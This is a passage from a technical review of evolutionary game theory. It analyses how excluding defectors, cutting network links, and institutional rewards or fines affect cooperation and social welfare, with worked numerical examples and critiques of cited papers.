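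Defectors can also exclude cooperators, as some do in the lattice model of *Antisocial peer exclusion does not eliminate the effectiveness of prosocial peer exclusion* (2024). This greatly weakens network reciprocity when no cooperators exclude defectors. When some do, cooperation survives unless excluding others lowers the excluder's payoff only slightly. It often survives through cycles in which strategies displace one another. These cycles can involve both kinds of excluder together with non-excluding cooperators, non-excluding defectors, or both.

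### Removing players and cutting links

A group can also keep defectors out from the start. *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nakamaru and Yokoyama, 2014) simulates groups that judge candidates by reputation. Cooperation lasted when every member had to approve each new member, but not when anyone could join, even though players could avoid groups they distrusted.

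When a group meets repeatedly, the effect of exclusion depends on when it happens. In *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022), excluders pay to monitor the game and remove all defectors in a chosen round. The defectors lose their share of that round and all later ones. If the game ends before that round, excluders have paid for monitoring and gained nothing.

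Expulsion can help cooperation even when both cooperators and defectors use it. *Bilateral costly expulsions resolve the public goods dilemma* (Wang and Perc, 2021) shows with averaged equations that cooperators gain on defectors as the cost of expulsion rises, provided that players meet their own type more often than the other. This is possibly because defectors then have more defectors around them to expel, and so incur higher costs. In *Robust cooperation against mutations via costly expulsion* (2020), expulsion on a lattice also protects clusters of cooperators against mutation. Once the clusters have formed, a moderate mutation rate helps them expand.

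In *Individual's expulsion to nasty environment promotes cooperation in public goods games* (2009), players sometimes copy a more successful neighbour and sometimes cut links to leave the neighbourhood with the most defection. Cooperation was highest when players did some of each, and cutting links still helped when the number of links per player was limited.

### Why exclusion is harder to analyse than a fine

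In the five-player example, a defector earns 0.4 more than a cooperator would in its place, whatever the others do. An institution that fines every defector slightly more than 0.4 therefore makes cooperation more profitable than defection, however common cooperators are. If the institution instead excludes each defector with probability q, then in a well-mixed population q must exceed about 41% for a few cooperators to spread, but only 17% to stop a few defectors from spreading among cooperators. The required probability changes because the benefit to the others of excluding one defector depends on how many people still share the pot.

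On a network, the institution must know the make-up of each group, not just the average number of cooperators per group. For five-player groups, the exact method for weak selection can require equations for sets of up to six players.

One special case is simple. If exclusion never fails and everyone is either an excluder or a defector, each excluder earns (r − 1)c minus γ per defector, and defectors always earn nothing. These payoffs are linear in the number of defectors, so the pair-approximation equations of Wang, Perc and Szolnoki apply, although their own examples cover punishment and rewards, not exclusion. On a large regular network with k neighbours per player, weak selection and pairwise comparison, a few excluders can spread if

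γ < (k + 1)(r − 1)c/(k(k + 1) − 3).

With four neighbours and r = 3, the limit is 0.59, compared with 0.5 in a well-mixed population. On the same network, punishers who pay 0.2 per fine can spread from small numbers only if each fine exceeds 1.8.

The network helps rare excluders because they tend to have other excluders as neighbours, and so have fewer defectors to exclude. When excluders are common, clustering hurts them because those next to a group of defectors must exclude many of them. If excluding each defector lowers an excluder's payoff by 2, excluders need to start as 86% of the population on the network, compared with 75% in a well-mixed population.

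Adding plain cooperators makes the payoffs nonlinear because, with perfect exclusion, the first excluder in a group removes all the defectors, and a second changes nobody else's payoff. Wang, Perc and Szolnoki's general equations can handle nonlinear payoffs, as they do for pool punishment, but there appears to be no published analysis that applies them to exclusion. Because the equations assume weak selection, they would also miss alliances like the one Szolnoki and Chen found.

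Cutting links also makes the analysis harder because the state must include the network as well as the strategies. Six players have 15 possible links, which can form 32,768 networks. Each network allows 64 arrangements of strategies, so there are about 2.1 million states. Su and colleagues' theory of changing networks does not cover links that players cut in response to defection.

Nobody appears to have derived a cost-optimal exclusion policy for a network. Wang and colleagues derived optimal incentives for structured populations, but only for rewards and fines. *Exploring optimal institutional incentives for public cooperation* also covers only rewards and fines, in well-mixed populations. The smallest effective probability of exclusion changes as cooperation spreads, unlike the smallest effective reward or fine in the donation game, so an optimal exclusion policy would probably have to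 change too. If exclusion cuts links, the planner must also consider how each cut affects who can influence whom later.

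## Does the cheapest incentive also leave the population best off?

The cheapest incentive often does not leave the population best off, because an institution that minimises its own spending ignores what the players gain or lose. Social welfare is the population's total payoff, including rewards received and fines paid, minus what the institution spends. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, found that the incentives that produce the most cooperation often do not produce the most welfare. The review *Cooperation versus social welfare* by Han, Song and colleagues (2026) attributes such conflicts to costs that studies of cooperation tend to overlook.

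### What a unit of spending buys

The efficiency ratio, a, is the payoff a recipient gains for each unit the institution spends. If a is 0.8, a fifth of the money is lost on the way, for example to administration.

Suppose that 60 of 100 players cooperate in a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Each cooperator adds b − c = 1 to the total payoff. If the institution spends 1 on each cooperator, the result is:

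| a | Payoff from the game | Rewards received | Institution's spending | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 48 | 60 | 48 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1.5 | 60 | 90 | 60 | 90 |

With i cooperators and spending of θ on each, welfare is

i × [b − c + (a − 1)θ].

When a is 1, a reward only transfers money, so θ cancels out of the welfare total and the reward affects welfare only by changing how many players cooperate. When a is below 1, every payment destroys some value. When a is above 1, every payment adds value, even if the recipient contributes nothing, so welfare grows without limit as spending rises. For example, spending 1,000 on each of the 60 cooperators at a = 1.5 would raise welfare to 30,060.

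A fine always lowers welfare directly, because the institution pays to impose it and nobody receives what the defector loses. If fining each of the 40 defectors costs the institution 1 and the defector 1, welfare falls from 60 to −20. A fine can raise welfare only by increasing cooperation afterwards.

### When a reward is worth its cost

Two papers use Duong and Han's model of a well-mixed population but optimise social welfare instead of cost. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* covers rewards. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) also covers fines and gives fuller proofs.

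Their results include a minimum efficiency, which is close to c/b in a large population. The institution must spend c/a to compensate a cooperator for the cost c, and the cooperator's partners gain b, so the payment is worthwhile only if b > c/a, or a > c/b. The exact threshold for N players is (c(N − 1) + b)/(Nb), which is 0.505 in the example. In a large population playing the public goods game in groups of five, with r = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is only 1/6, because a contributor loses 0.4 and gives the others 2.4 in total.

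Nguyen and colleagues prove that for a < 1 the reward that maximizes welfare is either zero or close to |δ|/a, where |δ| is the cooperators' payoff disadvantage. The stronger the selection, the closer a nonzero optimum must be to that value. When selection is weak, players hardly respond to the reward, so it is best to pay nothing.

### A total that stops too early

Both papers' welfare totals cover only the time until one strategy takes over, as does Duong and Han's cost function. The welfare totals therefore leave out the period of full cooperation that the incentive is meant to bring about.

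The omission can reverse the ranking of policies. In the example with a = 0.8 and very strong selection, defectors always take over without a reward, and total welfare is about 25,900. With a reward just above |δ|/a, or 1.28, cooperators always take over, but total welfare is about 23,000. The rewarded population cooperates more before the takeover but loses a quarter of the value to wasted spending, and the full cooperation that follows adds nothing to the total.

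At moderate selection (β = 1), the formulas give:

| a | Spending per cooperator with the highest total welfare | Long-run cooperation at that level | Cheapest spending for 99% cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.27 | 43% | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 97% | 1.07 |
| 1.5 | No limit | Approaches 100% | 0.71 |

(The last column corrects the formula that Nguyen and colleagues print for the smallest sufficient reward, which divides only one of its two terms by a. For a = 0.8 the printed version gives 1.08, at which defectors almost always win.)

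Averaging welfare over all time removes the optimum of 43% cooperation. With rare mutations and payments that continue under full cooperation, the best spending level for a = 0.8 is about 1.35, which yields 99.7% cooperation. For a = 1, average welfare rises as long as cooperation does. Part of the conflict between welfare and cooperation in these papers therefore comes from the choice of when to stop summing welfare.

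### Rewards against fines

Fines are the cheaper tool for reaching high levels of cooperation, but rewards often do better on welfare because the recipients keep the money. Nguyen and colleagues derive a condition for rewards to give at least as much welfare as fines of every size. If the two tools are equally efficient, the condition is

a ≥ (N − 2)/(N + 2(N − 1)H),

where H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1). For 100 players the right-hand side is 0.087, so rewards win even if more than 90% of the money is wasted. The paper's abstract describes this as a comparison for any given budget, but the theorem compares rewards and fines that have the same effect on a recipient's payoff. Their total costs can be very different.

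Like the cost formulas, the theorem assumes that the first mutant is equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, using the long-run weights instead raises the efficiency at which rewards become the better choice from below 0.09 to about 0.81. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that unequal mutation could substantially change the best policy.

They also report that the best fine is usually zero unless b/c is exceptionally large, and they use a ratio of 25 to get a best fine above zero. Here again the total leaves out full cooperation, when a fine costs nothing because there is nobody to punish. Over a long period, a fine that is rarely needed could bring more benefit than it costs at a much lower ratio.

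### Population-wide and local rewards on a lattice

*Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* relies on simulation for networks. It repeats Han and colleagues' comparison of population-wide and local rewards on a lattice, again with a temptation of 1.8, but simulates only 50 generations and averages the results of ten runs.

When the institution paid cooperators with at least one defecting neighbour, the cheapest local reward that produced more than 90% cooperation was about 2.6, and the best for welfare among those rewards was about 3.0. The gap was similar when local rewards went to all cooperators. Under the population-wide scheme with no cut-off, the cheapest reward was also the best for welfare when a was at most 1, but not when it was higher. With a cut-off between 90% and 100% cooperation, some rewards produced higher welfare than the cheapest one.

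The gap between rewards of 2.6 and 3.0 is weak evidence that low cost and high welfare generally conflict. The paper rescales cost and welfare separately from 0 to 1, so its charts do not show how much welfare the larger reward adds. The short runs may also have affected which reward was cheapest. Both rewards are below the 4.2 needed to convert a lone defector, so the institution may have to keep paying. With a reward above 5.2, the payments usually end.

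The welfare optimum is also hard to explain. The paper sets a to 1 unless otherwise stated, so welfare is the payoff from the game. Two neighbouring cooperators earn 2 between them, a cooperator and a defector earn 1.8, and two defectors earn nothing. Full cooperation therefore gives the highest payoff, and rewards above 3.0 that achieve it should produce more welfare than a reward of 3.0.

The same payoffs show when local targeting matters for welfare. Converting the last defector in the population raises the total payoff by 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 per generation. Suppose that each paid cooperator must receive 5.5 and that a is 0.5:

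| Who is paid | Institution's spending | Value wasted | Generations to recover the waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defector's four neighbours | 44 | 22 | 28 |
| All 9,999 cooperators | About 110,000 | About 55,000 | About 69,000 |

If a were 1, neither scheme would waste anything, so both would produce the same welfare even though one would cost 2,500 times as much as the other. An institution with a limited budget therefore cannot rely on a welfare objective with a = 1 to choose between schemes.

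### Supporting players who reward or punish

An institution can also subsidise players who provide incentives themselves. In their study of peer incentives, Nguyen and colleagues simulated this on a lattice of 10,000 players that included plain cooperators, defectors, and cooperators who pay a fee to punish defectors or reward other cooperators. If the fee is 0.6 and its effect is 3, the combined payoffs from one interaction are:

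| Pair | Combined payoff |
|---|---|
| Two defectors | 2 |
| Defector and plain cooperator | 5 |
| Defector and punisher | 1.4 |
| Two plain cooperators | 6 |
| Plain cooperator and rewarder | 8.4 |
| Two rewarders | 10.8 |

A punisher and a defector who meet are together worse off than two defectors. A rewarder turns 0.6 into 3, an efficiency ratio of 5.

The simulations fit this arithmetic. Cooperation was highest when the institution subsidised both punishers and rewarders. Subsidising punishers alone increased cooperation more than subsidising rewarders alone, but peer rewards were better for welfare. Subsidising plain cooperators had little effect on cooperation and did not improve welfare. When the institution used fines instead, cooperation increased only if defectors were fined. Fining rewarders alone reduced welfare about twice as much as fining punishers alone.

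These results depend on peer incentives having a large enough effect. With a fee of 0.6 and an effect of 1 or less, cooperation fell almost to zero whichever group the institution subsidised or fined. The welfare advantage of peer rewards also depends on the effect being larger than the fee. If the two were equal, a reward would only move payoff from one player to another.

### Formulas for one population, simulations for the other

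This research uses formulas for well-mixed populations and simulations for networks. Nguyen and colleagues explain that their formulas rely on the constant payoff gap. The 2025 paper describes analysis and simulation as complementary. According to the peer-incentive study, simulations can reveal spatial effects that the equations may miss.

In its own well-mixed equations, for example, subsidies can cancel the disadvantages of both punishers and rewarders only if the punishers' subsidy divided by their fee, plus the rewarders' subsidy divided by theirs, equals exactly 1, with both subsidies measured relative to what plain cooperators receive. Otherwise, the four strategies cannot coexist at equilibrium. In simulations on the lattice, all four survived over a range of low fees and large effects.

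Results from a lattice may not hold on other networks either. Cimpeanu and colleagues found that rewards given carelessly on scale-free networks can reduce cooperation while using up the budget, which would also lower welfare if a is at most 1.

Analytical results about cost on networks do not automatically apply to welfare. Wang and colleagues found that the cheapest incentive on a regular network is twice the smallest effective one, m, but that result depends on squaring the cost. Welfare measures spending in the same units as payoffs, without squaring. In their equation for the spread of cooperation, the welfare lost in raising the share of cooperators slightly above p is then proportional to

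[(1 − p)(b − c) + p(1/a − 1)μ]/(μ − m),

where μ is the reward that a cooperator receives per interaction and a is at most 1. The loss consists of the benefit forgone while some players still defect, (1 − p)(b − c), and the spending that never reaches cooperators, p(1/a − 1)μ. For any positive m, the expression falls as μ rises, at every level of cooperation. The best reward for welfare is therefore the largest for which the equation still holds, and not 2m. The same choice is also the fastest.

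A cheaper incentive can be less fair even when it leaves welfare almost unchanged. In the earlier example of two stars with linked hubs, rewarding only the hubs costs less than a tenth as much as rewarding all 102 players. With a = 1 and very weak selection, the two policies produce practically the same welfare, but the cheaper one pays only the two hubs, who already have far more neighbours than anyone else.
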